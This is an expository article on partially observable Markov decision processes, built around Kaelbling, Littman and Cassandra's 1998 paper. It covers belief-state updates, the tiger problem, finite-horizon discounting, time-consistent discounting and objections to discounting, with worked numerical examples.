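# Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains: the finite-horizon discounted model and its use in agent design

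## The problem and the model

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the true state of the world. The agent's actions have uncertain effects, its sensors give imperfect information about what happened, and it receives rewards and penalties. Solving a POMDP means finding the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average. In the finite-horizon discounted version, the agent counts reward over a fixed number of future steps and gives less weight to later reward. Control engineers and operations researchers developed the model in the 1960s and 1970s. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) presented it to researchers in artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

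"Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" opens with the example of a robot navigating a large office building. The robot moves from one hallway intersection to the next, but its moves are unreliable. Sometimes it stays put or goes too far, and when it turns it may overshoot. Its sensors are also unreliable, and sometimes register a corridor as a corner or a T-junction as an L-junction. A perfect map doesn't solve the robot's problem, because the map shows what every junction looks like but not which one the robot is at.

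Engineers often handle uncertainty about a robot's position with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate as a bell curve around one best guess. This works badly when the likely positions are far apart. The robot might be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A single bell curve would peak around the fifth or sixth floor, where the robot probably isn't. Even with a good estimate, the robot still has to choose what to do. It could act as if it were in the most likely place, or spend time looking for a landmark or reading a sign.

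### The Markov decision process

The POMDP builds on a simpler model, the Markov decision process or MDP, in which the agent's actions can go wrong but the agent always sees where it has ended up. An MDP has four parts:

- S, a finite set of states of the world. For the robot, a state could be an intersection together with the direction the robot faces.
- A, a finite set of actions, such as "go forward" and "turn left".
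- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the immediate reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes another office robot, which fetches mail and coffee. When it tries to move to the next location, it succeeds 90% of the time and stays where it is the other 10%. In the notation above, T(s, move, next location) = 0.9 and T(s, move, s) = 0.1.

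The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next-state probabilities T and the reward R depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. The designer can often make this assumption hold by including more information in the state. For example, if a robot's wheels slip more just after a turn, the state can record whether the robot has just turned. Adding this information increases the number of states.

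Solving an MDP gives a policy, which in the simplest case is a table with one action for each state. The robot looks up its current state in the table and takes the action listed there.

### Adding observations

A POMDP keeps all four parts and adds two more:

- Ω, a finite set of observations the agent can receive.
- O, the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after it takes action a and the world lands in state s′.

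The agent acts, the world changes, and the agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state and the action that led to it. For the office robot, O would record how often a T-junction registers as a T and how often as an L. Some authors put the observation before the action. The two conventions are equivalent, though Kaelbling and colleagues note that converting a model from one to the other can increase the number of states.

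If the observation always identifies the true state, the POMDP is an MDP. If the agent gets the same observation whatever happens, it can only follow a fixed sequence of actions. In most real problems, observations give the agent some information about the state but don't fully identify it.

The agent can no longer use the table that solved the MDP, because it doesn't know which row to look up. The obvious fix is to index the table by observation, so that the agent acts on whatever it sensed last. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) gives a small example where it is easy to work out how well this does. Four squares, numbered 0 to 3, stand in a row, and square 2 is the goal. The agent can move left or right. Moves never fail, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent can sense only whether it is on the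 goal square. Either action from the goal earns a reward of 1 and puts the agent at random on one of the other three squares.

Squares 0, 1 and 3 look identical, so a rule based on the latest observation must prescribe the same move in all three. If that move is "right", the agent reaches the goal from squares 0 and 1 but pushes against the wall forever from square 3. If it starts on one of the three at random, it collects two rewards on average before it gets stuck. With "left" it averages half a reward.

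The agent can escape the trap by choosing its moves at random. If it goes left or right with equal probability, it needs four moves on average to reach the goal. The best possible bias, going right about 72% of the time, reduces that to about 2.9. An agent that can remember its last couple of moves does better still by repeating the sequence right, right, left. This takes two moves from square 0, one from square 1 and three from square 3, for an average of two.

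The gap between 2.9 moves and 2 is modest, but forgetting does far more harm in other problems. Cassandra and colleagues point out that even the best policy that treats observations as if they were states can perform arbitrarily badly. Some people still defend memoryless policies because they take little memory to store and are easy to predict. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) report that on a large benchmark of POMDPs, one method for finding such policies came within 20% of the optimal value in 60% of the problems. That is respectable, but the shortfall was larger in the other 40%. Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every instance as problems grow.

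In general, the best action depends on everything the agent has done and observed so far. Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent summarize that history in a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the world might be in. The agent then chooses its actions based on the belief state.

### Acting and finding out

An agent that doesn't know where it is may do well to find out before doing anything else. Earlier work on planning in artificial intelligence roughly separated actions for learning about the world from actions for changing it. It used logics of knowledge, in which an action could require that the agent already know some fact, and most planners treated sensing as a special kind of step. One planner, CNLP, let a proposition be only true, false or unknown. Kaelbling and colleagues object that this rules out degrees of knowledge. Someone who is fairly sure of the combination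 to a lock, for example, might reasonably try it before looking it up.

A POMDP has only one kind of action. T describes how an action changes the world, O describes what the agent observes afterward, and R gives the reward. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* treats actions this way because nearly everything an agent does both changes the world and gives the agent information. If a robot stops to ask for directions, it learns something but also arrives later. If it drives into a dead end, it has moved, and the crash gives it information about where it is.

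The designer therefore does not need to write a rule for when the agent should stop and look around. Reading a sign earns no reward in itself, so a good policy includes it only when the better decisions that follow are worth more than the delay. This comparison is part of the same calculation that determines every other action.

### The tiger problem

The standard small example is the tiger problem, which Cassandra and colleagues introduced in 1994 as a modified version of a classic puzzle. The 1998 paper gives it exact numbers. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen.

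The model fits in a small table. It has two states, "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right", and two observations, "hear the tiger on the left" and "hear the tiger on the right".

| Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left | Reward if the tiger is on the right | Next state | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | tiger left or right, 0.5 each | either one, 0.5 each |
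| Open right door | +10 | −100 | tiger left or right, 0.5 each | either one, 0.5 each |
| Listen | −1 | −1 | unchanged | correct side 0.85, wrong side 0.15 |

Opening a door starts a new round, with the tiger behind a random door. The agent hears nothing informative at that moment, so it begins every round with no idea where the tiger is.

An agent that opens a door with no information has an expected reward of (−100 + 10)/2 = −45, while listening has a reward of −1. After listening once, the agent has an 85% chance of picking the right door, but its expected reward for opening it is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still a loss. The agent should therefore listen more than once. How many times it should listen, and what it should do when the sounds disagree, depend on how many steps remain.

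Researchers still use the tiger problem as a test. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on large language models played it for up to 20 steps, with 40 episodes for each method. One agent simply reacted, and another also kept a description of its beliefs in ordinary language. Both averaged zero listens, succeeded in 32 of the 40 episodes and had a mean return of −12 (32 rewards of 10 and eight penalties of 100). Blind guessing would succeed in about 20 episodes, so the agents probably had some clue before they chose. But an agent that never listens has to be right ten times in eleven to break even, and these were right four times in five. Writing down its beliefs didn't help the second agent because it didn't change how the agent acted.

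### Where the model came from

Surveys disagree about whom to credit for the POMDP. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Alvin Drake with the first explicit POMDP, while *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) begins its history of the model with Karl Johan Åström. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) traces the use of belief states in control to Stratonovich, Åström and Dynkin in the early 1960s. Drake's MIT dissertation dealt with a communications problem in which a source emits symbols, a noisy channel garbles some of them, and the receiver has to work out what the source sent. The true symbol is the hidden state and the received symbol is the observation.

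Åström (1965) treated the general control problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. According to *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021), he considered a Markov process that the controller cannot see and represented measurement errors with a matrix of probabilities. He looked for the controls that minimise expected total cost when each choice may depend on every measurement so far, and found them by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last decision.

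That settled what an optimal controller is, but computing one was still difficult because there are infinitely many possible belief states. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, made the computation possible when only a finite number of decisions remain. They showed that the best achievable payoff then has a simple geometric form, and they gave an algorithm that uses it, with a machine-maintenance problem as their example. By the time of Monahan's survey, the applications included quality control, internal auditing and deciding when to stop a process. The operations researcher Ronald Howard had described an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads, and Monahan added fog over the pond to represent partial observability.

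### The 1998 paper's aims and limits

Little of this had reached artificial intelligence researchers who worked on planning. Their planners mostly assumed a known starting state and actions with predictable effects, so a plan could be a list of steps. When Cassandra and colleagues presented the POMDP to that audience in 1994, they also reported that the existing algorithms for solving it were highly inefficient.

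Kaelbling and colleagues state two contributions in their 1998 paper. They retell results from operations research, without claiming to have invented the model, and connect them to related work in artificial intelligence. They also introduce the witness algorithm, a new method for solving POMDPs exactly that avoids generating every candidate plan.

"Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains" identifies two planners, BURIDAN and C-BURIDAN, as the closest related work in its own field. BURIDAN uses probabilities to represent its starting state and the effects of its actions, but it makes no observations along the way. C-BURIDAN adds observations. Both look for a plan that reaches a goal with sufficient probability, whereas a POMDP agent accumulates reward and can continue indefinitely.

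The authors acknowledge that their methods require a complete and correct model of the world. Every probability in T and O and every reward in R must be known before planning begins, so the agent can be unsure where it is but not how the world works. For the office robot, somebody must already have measured how often the wheels slip and how often the sensors misread each kind of junction. The authors leave open how an agent might acquire such a model, but suggest that techniques for learning hidden Markov models, which describe the same kind of hidden process without the actions, could be extended to do this.

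Kaelbling and colleagues' methods also need the states listed one by one, which they call a weakness. For example, Boutilier and colleagues describe the mail-and-coffee robot's world with six features: five possible locations, five levels of tidiness in the laboratory, and four yes-or-no facts such as whether the robot is carrying coffee, which makes 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 states. With seven actions, a full table for T has 7 × 400 × 400 entries, or 1.12 million, most of them zero. One more yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states and quadruples the table. More compact descriptions existed in 1998, and some algorithms could work on them directly, but Kaelbling and colleagues saw no evidence yet that these made planning significantly faster.

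## Counting reward over a finite horizon with a discount

A designer who wants an agent to earn the most reward on average needs a rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The rule must set how far ahead the agent counts rewards and how much a later reward is worth compared with an earlier one. Kaelbling and colleagues define three such rules. Below, r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after that, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes.

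- The finite-horizon value over k steps is E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁]. Every reward up to the last step counts in full, and later ones count for nothing.
- The infinite-horizon discounted value is E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The finite-horizon discounted value is E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁]. With γ = 1 it is the same as the plain sum over k steps.

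The undiscounted sum requires a fixed number of steps k, but a designer rarely knows exactly how long an agent will run. Without that limit, an agent that earns 1 on every step and an agent that earns 1 on every hundredth step both have an infinite total, so the totals can't be used to rank them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the totals are 20 and about 1. Kaelbling and colleagues use the discounted sum over k steps for all their finite-horizon results, setting γ to 1 where they want no discount.

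### Working backwards from the last step

It is easiest to see how to maximise this sum in an MDP, where the agent sees the state. Let Vₜ(s) be the most discounted reward the agent can expect from state s with t steps to go. With no steps left it can earn nothing, so V₀(s) = 0. For every larger t,

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Vₜ₋₁(s′) ]

The bracket holds the immediate reward for action a, plus γ times the average value of the states that a might lead to, with one fewer step to go. The agent takes the action that makes the bracket largest. Because Vₜ depends only on Vₜ₋₁, a program can compute V₁ for every state, then V₂, and so on. This method is called value iteration. Each sweep through the states uses every entry of the transition table once, which takes 1.12 million multiplications for the mail-and-coffee robot.

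For example, suppose a robot can work in either of two rooms. A step of work gives a reward of 1 in room A and 3 in room B. From A, the robot can instead try to move to B, which gives no reward on that step and succeeds 90% of the time. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Steps to go | Work in A | Move to B | Best action in A | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | work | 1.00 | 3.00 |
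| 2 | 1.90 | 2.52 | move | 2.52 | 5.70 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 4.84 | move | 4.84 | 8.13 |

The 2.52 for moving with two steps to go is 0.9 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1). On its last step the robot should stay and work, because it has no time left to benefit from the better room. With two or more steps to go it should move. The best policy is therefore nonstationary, meaning it needs a separate table of actions for each number of steps remaining. With an infinite discounted horizon, the expected future from a given state is the same at every step, so the policy doesn't need to change over time. Ronald Howard proved in 1960 that some stationary policy is then optimal from every starting state. In this example it is "go to B and work there".

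Kaelbling and colleagues number the value functions differently in the text and pseudocode of their 1998 paper, which matters to anyone programming the method. In the text, V₁ is the reward on the last step, but the pseudocode starts with V₁(s) = 0 for all states. The pseudocode's V₂ is therefore the text's V₁, and the whole sequence is shifted by one, with the same values.

To use software written for infinite horizons on a finite-horizon problem, planners usually add the step number to the state, which multiplies the number of states by the length of the horizon. A robot problem with 400 states and a 90-step horizon would then have 36,000 states. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) models the inspection and repair of deteriorating equipment as a POMDP, and uses the infinite discounted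 horizon to avoid this growth.

### The discount as a chance of stopping

The discount factor γ can be read as the probability that a run continues after each step. The agent then collects the reward i steps ahead with probability γⁱ, so its expected undiscounted total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which equals the discounted sum. With γ = 0.95, a run has a 5% chance of stopping after each step and lasts 20 steps on average.

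The average run length is somewhat misleading because a few runs last very long. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which only half the total weight remains. At γ = 0.95 that is 14 steps. Hutter remarks that an agent with this discount won't plan farther than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

If the discount factor γ is treated as the probability that a run continues after each step, a run with a finite horizon ends by chance or at step k, whichever comes first. With γ = 0.9 and k = 10, an agent acts about 6.5 times on average.

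Either a finite horizon or a discount keeps the sum of rewards finite, but there are reasons to use both. Bhustali and colleagues note that γ can be 1 when the horizon is finite, but that planners sometimes keep a discount to model inflation. They suggest putting such effects into the rewards instead, to avoid confusion. Kaelbling and colleagues use both because they mostly want the infinite-horizon value, V*, and they reach it by computing discounted finite-horizon values for longer and longer horizons.

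### How far ahead is far enough

To see how quickly this works, let Rmax be the largest size of any single reward, positive or negative. Everything the agent earns after the first t steps adds up to at most

γᵗRmax + γᵗ⁺¹Rmax + … = γᵗRmax / (1 − γ)

so Vₜ and V* can't differ by more than this at any state. The largest total that any agent could earn is Rmax/(1 − γ), which means that the first t steps cover a fraction 1 − γᵗ of it. To cover 99%, the planner needs γᵗ to be no more than 0.01. With γ = 1 the bound disappears, and there is no guarantee that the values settle down at all.

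| γ | Average run | Steps that cover half | Steps that cover 99% | Stopping bound for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 1.98 |

The last column is for a rule that decides when to stop computing. Kaelbling and colleagues stop when Vₜ and Vₜ₋₁ differ by less than ε at every state, instead of working out the number of sweeps in advance. The planner then uses the greedy policy for Vₜ, which takes the action that looks best in each state when Vₜ is used as the value of future states. The value of this policy is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimum from any state. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, that is 2 × 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.38. If each reward is at most 1, the largest possible total is 20, so the bound is about 2% of that total.

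This guarantee is often far too conservative. In the two-room example with ε = 0.01, value iteration stops after 56 sweeps, when V(B) is 29.92 against a true infinite-horizon value of 30. But the greedy policy is already optimal after one sweep, when V(A) is 1 and its true value is 26.7. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this happens often. The optimal action depends only on which option is better, and that ranking can be correct long before the values are accurate. In the tiger problem, too, the discounted policy settles into a fixed pattern once the horizon is long enough.

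### Fixed lifetimes and sliding horizons

After an agent computes Vₜ for t = 10 and takes its first action, the table it uses next depends on the type of horizon. With a fixed lifetime, it has nine steps left and uses the table for nine. With a sliding horizon, it looks ten steps ahead at every step and always uses the table for ten. Both agents take the same first action, but their outcomes can be very different.

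Suppose an agent will act exactly ten times, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and can collect a prize once. After the agent has waited k steps, the prize is worth 1.2ᵏ. Waiting one more step makes the prize 20% larger but discounts it by another 10%, so its discounted value is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. The agent should therefore wait nine times and collect the prize with its last action. The prize is then worth 1.2⁹ ≈ 5.16, which has a discounted value of 0.9⁹ × 5.16 ≈ 2.0.

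Now suppose an agent always plans as if it had two actions left. It compares taking the prize now with taking it on the next step, finds the next step 8% better, and waits. On the next step it makes the same comparison and waits again. After ten steps it has collected nothing. In this example, it does worse than an agent that cares only about immediate reward, which would take the prize at once and get 1.

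At each step, the sliding agent plans to collect the reward at the next step, but when that step comes, it postpones again. Economists call this time inconsistency, and people show it too. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, determine exactly which ways of weighting the future avoid the problem. They let the weights change as the agent ages, so that at each age k it has a set of weights for the rewards at later steps t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at each age are its original weights multiplied by a constant. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which plan is best. It is necessary because, if the ratio between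 the weights of two future steps changed as the agent aged, an environment could offer a choice between a reward at the earlier step and one at the later step, with sizes chosen so that the agent would switch from one to the other.

An agent with a fixed lifetime passes this test, with or without a discount, because it gives no weight to anything after its final step and the ratios between the weights of earlier steps never change. A sliding rule, in which the weight depends only on the delay, passes only if the weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on. As the agent ages by one step, every delay shortens by one, so the ratio between the weights for delays of three and two must equal the ratio for delays of two and one, and so on for longer delays. Lattimore and Hutter trace this result to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. A sliding window that cuts this sequence off fails because the ratio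 drops from γ to zero at the window's edge.

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, cutting off the horizon does no harm if the agent discounts by 0.9. The prize is worth 1/2 if collected at once, 2/3 after one wait, 3/4 after two, and slightly more after each further wait, but its value is bounded. An undiscounted agent with a two-step window waits forever. An agent with an infinite horizon and γ = 0.9 collects after two waits, because the discounted values are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, and the third is the highest. An agent with a two-step window and the same discount also collects after two waits, because by then waiting for 4/5 is worth only 0.72, against 0.75 for collecting immediately.

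Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little by changing its mind, so truncating a consistent discount does little damage if the window is long enough. When rewards are bounded and never negative, the tail bound limits the loss. A discounted agent with a window of H steps earns at least V_H, because each time the window moves on, the extra step can only add to what the agent expects. At γ = 0.95, a 90-step window therefore loses at most 1% of the largest possible total. This guarantee does not cover the prize that grows by 20% a step, because the prize grows faster than the discount shrinks it. If life had no end, even a consistent agent with γ = 0.9 would wait for it forever.

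Sliding windows are common in practice, for example in chess programs that search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in game playing, presumably because few games reward endless delay. Where inconsistency does matter, an agent that knows its preferences will change can allow for this when it plans. In one of their examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and choose on the next step between 3 at once and 1 followed by 3. It currently weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so these options are worth 8, 5 and 9. But on the next step it will weight the remaining two steps 3 and 1, and will prefer the option now worth 5. The agent should therefore take the 4 now, because it would not follow through on the plan worth 9.

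This method treats the agent's later selves as players in a game, and such games can have several solutions. The bounded prize with a two-step window has two. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) use such weights in the simplest way in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which studies agents that are part of the world they act in. They give each agent a fixed lifetime and compute its value recursively from the last step.

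### Choosing the horizon

A fixed lifetime is consistent, but someone has to choose it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the definition of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be built.

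If the designer knows the agent will run for m steps, planning for m steps is correct. Usually the designer doesn't know, because people are willing to run an agent for longer if it does well. A discount based on the chance of survival helps, but it replaces the arbitrary m with another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ). Any fixed value is too short for some task. In the 2006 paper, Hutter points out that an effective horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but much too short for chess.

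The horizon could also grow with the agent's age. If the weight on step k falls off as a power of k, such as 1/k², the agent at age k plans roughly k steps ahead. Hutter finds this appealing because people of a given age don't usually plan for many more years than they have already lived. The weights depend on the date, not the delay, so they pass Lattimore and Hutter's test.

Hutter shows that letting the undiscounted lifetime go to infinity, which looks like the cleanest solution, can fail. In his example, an agent earns l days of holiday for every √l consecutive days of work, and gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 days and then take 100 off. Repeatedly working two days and taking four off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. The longer its life, the longer it should work before it stops, and as the lifetime goes to infinity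 the agent works forever and never takes a holiday. Hutter's heading for this is "Immortal agents are lazy", although this agent never stops working. He leaves open whether the horizon is a side issue, as long as it is large and simple to describe, or a central problem for any planning system.

The form of the sum can matter as well as its length. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares two definitions of value for such agents. The iterative definition multiplies the total reward of each complete history up to step m by that history's probability, adds up the results and lets m go to infinity. The recursive definition, like the recursion for Vₜ, adds the next reward to the value of what follows and averages over what the agent might perceive next. In an MDP the two agree, because the probabilities of the next states always add up to one.

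In AIXI's mixture of environments, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one, and Leike and Hutter informally interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends. The other gives a tiny reward and the world continues with no further reward. The iterative definition of value counts only histories that reach a later step m. No history that starts with the first action does, so that action is worth zero and the agent chooses the second. Under the recursive definition, the agent chooses the first.

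Leike and Hutter do not argue about whether an agent should expect its world to end. They prefer the recursive definition because it makes the agent easier to approximate. With an infinite horizon, a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on a nearly optimal recursive agent, but for some versions of iterative AIXI, no program can do this. With a fixed lifetime, such a program exists under either definition.

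### Objections to discounting

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, argue that discounting is dangerous in robotics. A robot's costs are physical, such as time or energy, and they see no engineering meaning in counting energy for less when it is used later. They also prove that a discount can make an agent miss a goal it could reach.

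In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, so the trip from position 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and there is no cost after that. The agent could instead push against the wall at 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without a discount, staying at the wall has an infinite total cost, so the agent goes to the goal. With a discount factor γ, staying at the wall costs 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 10, while the discounted cost of the trip is 11.4, so the agent stays at the wall. It goes to the goal only if γ is above about 0.916.

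If γ = 0.9 is read as the probability that a run continues after each step, a run lasts ten steps on average, which is long enough to reach a goal five moves away. Waiting is still the sensible choice, because the run will probably end before the small penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for the trip. That decision is right if runs do end at random, but it is a mistake if the designer picked 0.9 only to keep the sum finite. Dropping the discount and keeping a finite horizon doesn't remove the difficulty. Over k undiscounted steps, waiting at the wall incurs a total penalty of k, so the agent needs a horizon of more than 15 steps before the trip is worthwhile.

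Georgiev and colleagues accept that a careful choice of γ could avoid the danger. Grand-Clément and Petrik proved in 2023 that every finite MDP has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising γ no longer improves the policy. The threshold is about 0.36 in the two-room example and about 0.916 for the six positions. But a designer doesn't usually know it before solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues prefer to let the agent stop at the goal and minimise the true, undiscounted cost.

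The designer can also change what the agent is rewarded for. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, with no discount, the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the goal. Kaelbling and colleagues report that this conversion from goal probability to reward works for fully observed problems and finite-horizon POMDPs. They also describe a conversion from discounted reward to goal probability for the same two classes.

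The conversion builds the random stopping into the problem itself. It rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and ends the run on each step with probability 1 − γ. When a run ends on a step with rescaled reward r, the agent lands in a goal state with probability r and in a dead end otherwise. The chance of reaching the goal is then (1 − γ) times the expected discounted total of the rescaled rewards, so the policy that maximises one also maximises the other. In the two-room example, a robot starting in A and acting optimally has a discounted value of 26.7, or 8.9 after dividing by the top reward of 3, and its chance of reaching the goal in the converted problem is 0.89. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of problem are computationally equivalent, and that the habit of using planners for goals and POMDPs for tasks that go on indefinitely is hard to justify technically.

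For endless tasks, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* suggests that many POMDP models should probably use average reward per step, with a discounted policy as a convenient approximation. Georgiev and colleagues also propose average cost as an alternative, but in their own example it doesn't make going to the goal optimal without a bonus. Suppose the agent returns to position 0 each time it reaches the goal. A round trip takes six steps, including the reset, and costs 15, an average of 2.5 per step, while the wall costs 1 per step. By the condition Georgiev and colleagues derive, going to the goal is optimal only if the agent gets a bonus of at least 9 for each arrival.

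The long-run average also doesn't depend on early rewards, so an agent could waste its first million steps and still have a perfect average. The average may not exist, either. If rewards of 1 and 0 come in alternating runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average so far keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. A discounted value can also fail to converge. If rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the average is a half, but at γ = 0.95 the discounted value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, alternates forever between 0.513 and 0.487. Hutter proved in 2006 that if both quantities converge, their limits are equal, for any discount with a finite total whose weights never increase. The choice between them therefore matters mainly for how the agent behaves early on, and in worlds where at least one of them doesn't converge.

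All of this assumes that a longer horizon would be better if the planner had enough compute for it. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, give a reason to doubt this that is separate from any safety argument for short horizons. They consider an agent that plans with an approximate model, for example one estimated from limited data, and split its loss into bias and variance. The bias is what the agent would lose through short-sightedness even with a perfect model. The variance is the additional loss from errors in its model. Raising γ towards the Blackwell factor reduces the bias, but it also gives those errors more future steps over which to affect the agent's plan.

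Lefebvre and Durand prove an upper limit on the total loss. The limit is lower when the agent's actions have little effect on which state comes next and when the states differ little in value. If actions don't affect the next state at all, an agent can use γ = 0 and consider only the immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand mention recommender systems whose current suggestions don't influence the results of later ones. For a POMDP, they replace the state with a compressed record of what the agent has done and seen, and they conclude that shorter horizons might be especially helpful when the state is hidden.

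Their result is more useful for deciding whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon than for choosing its exact length, because it only bounds the loss, and calculating the bound requires the true model, which the designer doesn't have. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model, so the variance is zero in their setting and the only reason to shorten the horizon is to reduce computation.

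## What the agent remembers: the belief state

Kaelbling and colleagues split a POMDP agent into two components. A state estimator computes a new belief state from the previous belief state, the last action and the new observation, without using rewards. A policy then chooses the next action from the new belief state, without receiving the raw observation.

Separating the estimator from the policy has practical advantages. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues point out in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) that engineers can replace a camera or improve the estimator without changing the policy, as long as the policy still receives a belief. After a failure, investigators can check whether the belief was far from the truth or the policy chose badly for some other reason. However, the estimator may track details that affect no decision.

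### Updating a belief

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent currently assigns to state s. The agent takes action a and receives observation o. It now needs b′(s′), the probability that the world has ended up in state s′. Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The agent can compute all three terms on the right from its model:

1. It predicts where the action has led, before looking at the observation: Pr(s′ | a, b) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s). This adds up every way of reaching s′.
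2. It weights each prediction by how well s′ explains the observation. The observation depends only on the new state and the action, so Pr(o | s′, a, b) is just O(s′, a, o).
3. It normalises, dividing by Pr(o | a, b) so that the new probabilities add up to one. This divisor is the sum of the weighted predictions over all states, and it is also the probability the agent gave to seeing o before it looked.

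Written out in full, the update is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The 1998 paper illustrates this with the row of four squares from the 1994 paper, numbered 1 to 4 with the goal at square 3. Walls and sensing work as before, but a move now goes the wrong way 10% of the time. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the other three squares. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

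| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Predicted after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Weighted by "no goal seen" | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Divided by the total, 0.667 | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The agent can be on square 1 only if its move failed, which has probability 0.1 × 0.333 from each of squares 1 and 2. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Most of the probability shifts to square 4, because an agent on square 2 would probably have reached the goal, while an agent on square 4 would have been pushing against the wall. The probabilities of squares 1 and 2 never drop to zero, because any move can fail.

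In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side and hears the tiger on the left, the weights are 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for the left and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the right. Dividing by their sum gives 0.85 and 0.15. Each further sound on the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

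| Sounds heard, all on the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

A sound on the right divides the odds by the same factor, so a left and a right cancel out.

### Why the belief is enough

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, meaning that once the agent has the correct belief, it can learn nothing more about the current state from its past actions and observations. This follows from the Markov assumption that the past affects the future only through the current state. If two different histories lead to the same belief, any plan has the same distribution of outcomes after either one.

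For example, an agent that has heard left, right, left has the same belief as one that has heard a single left, and both should act the same way when they have the same number of steps to go. Since opposite sounds cancel, the agent could store just the difference between the number of left and right sounds.

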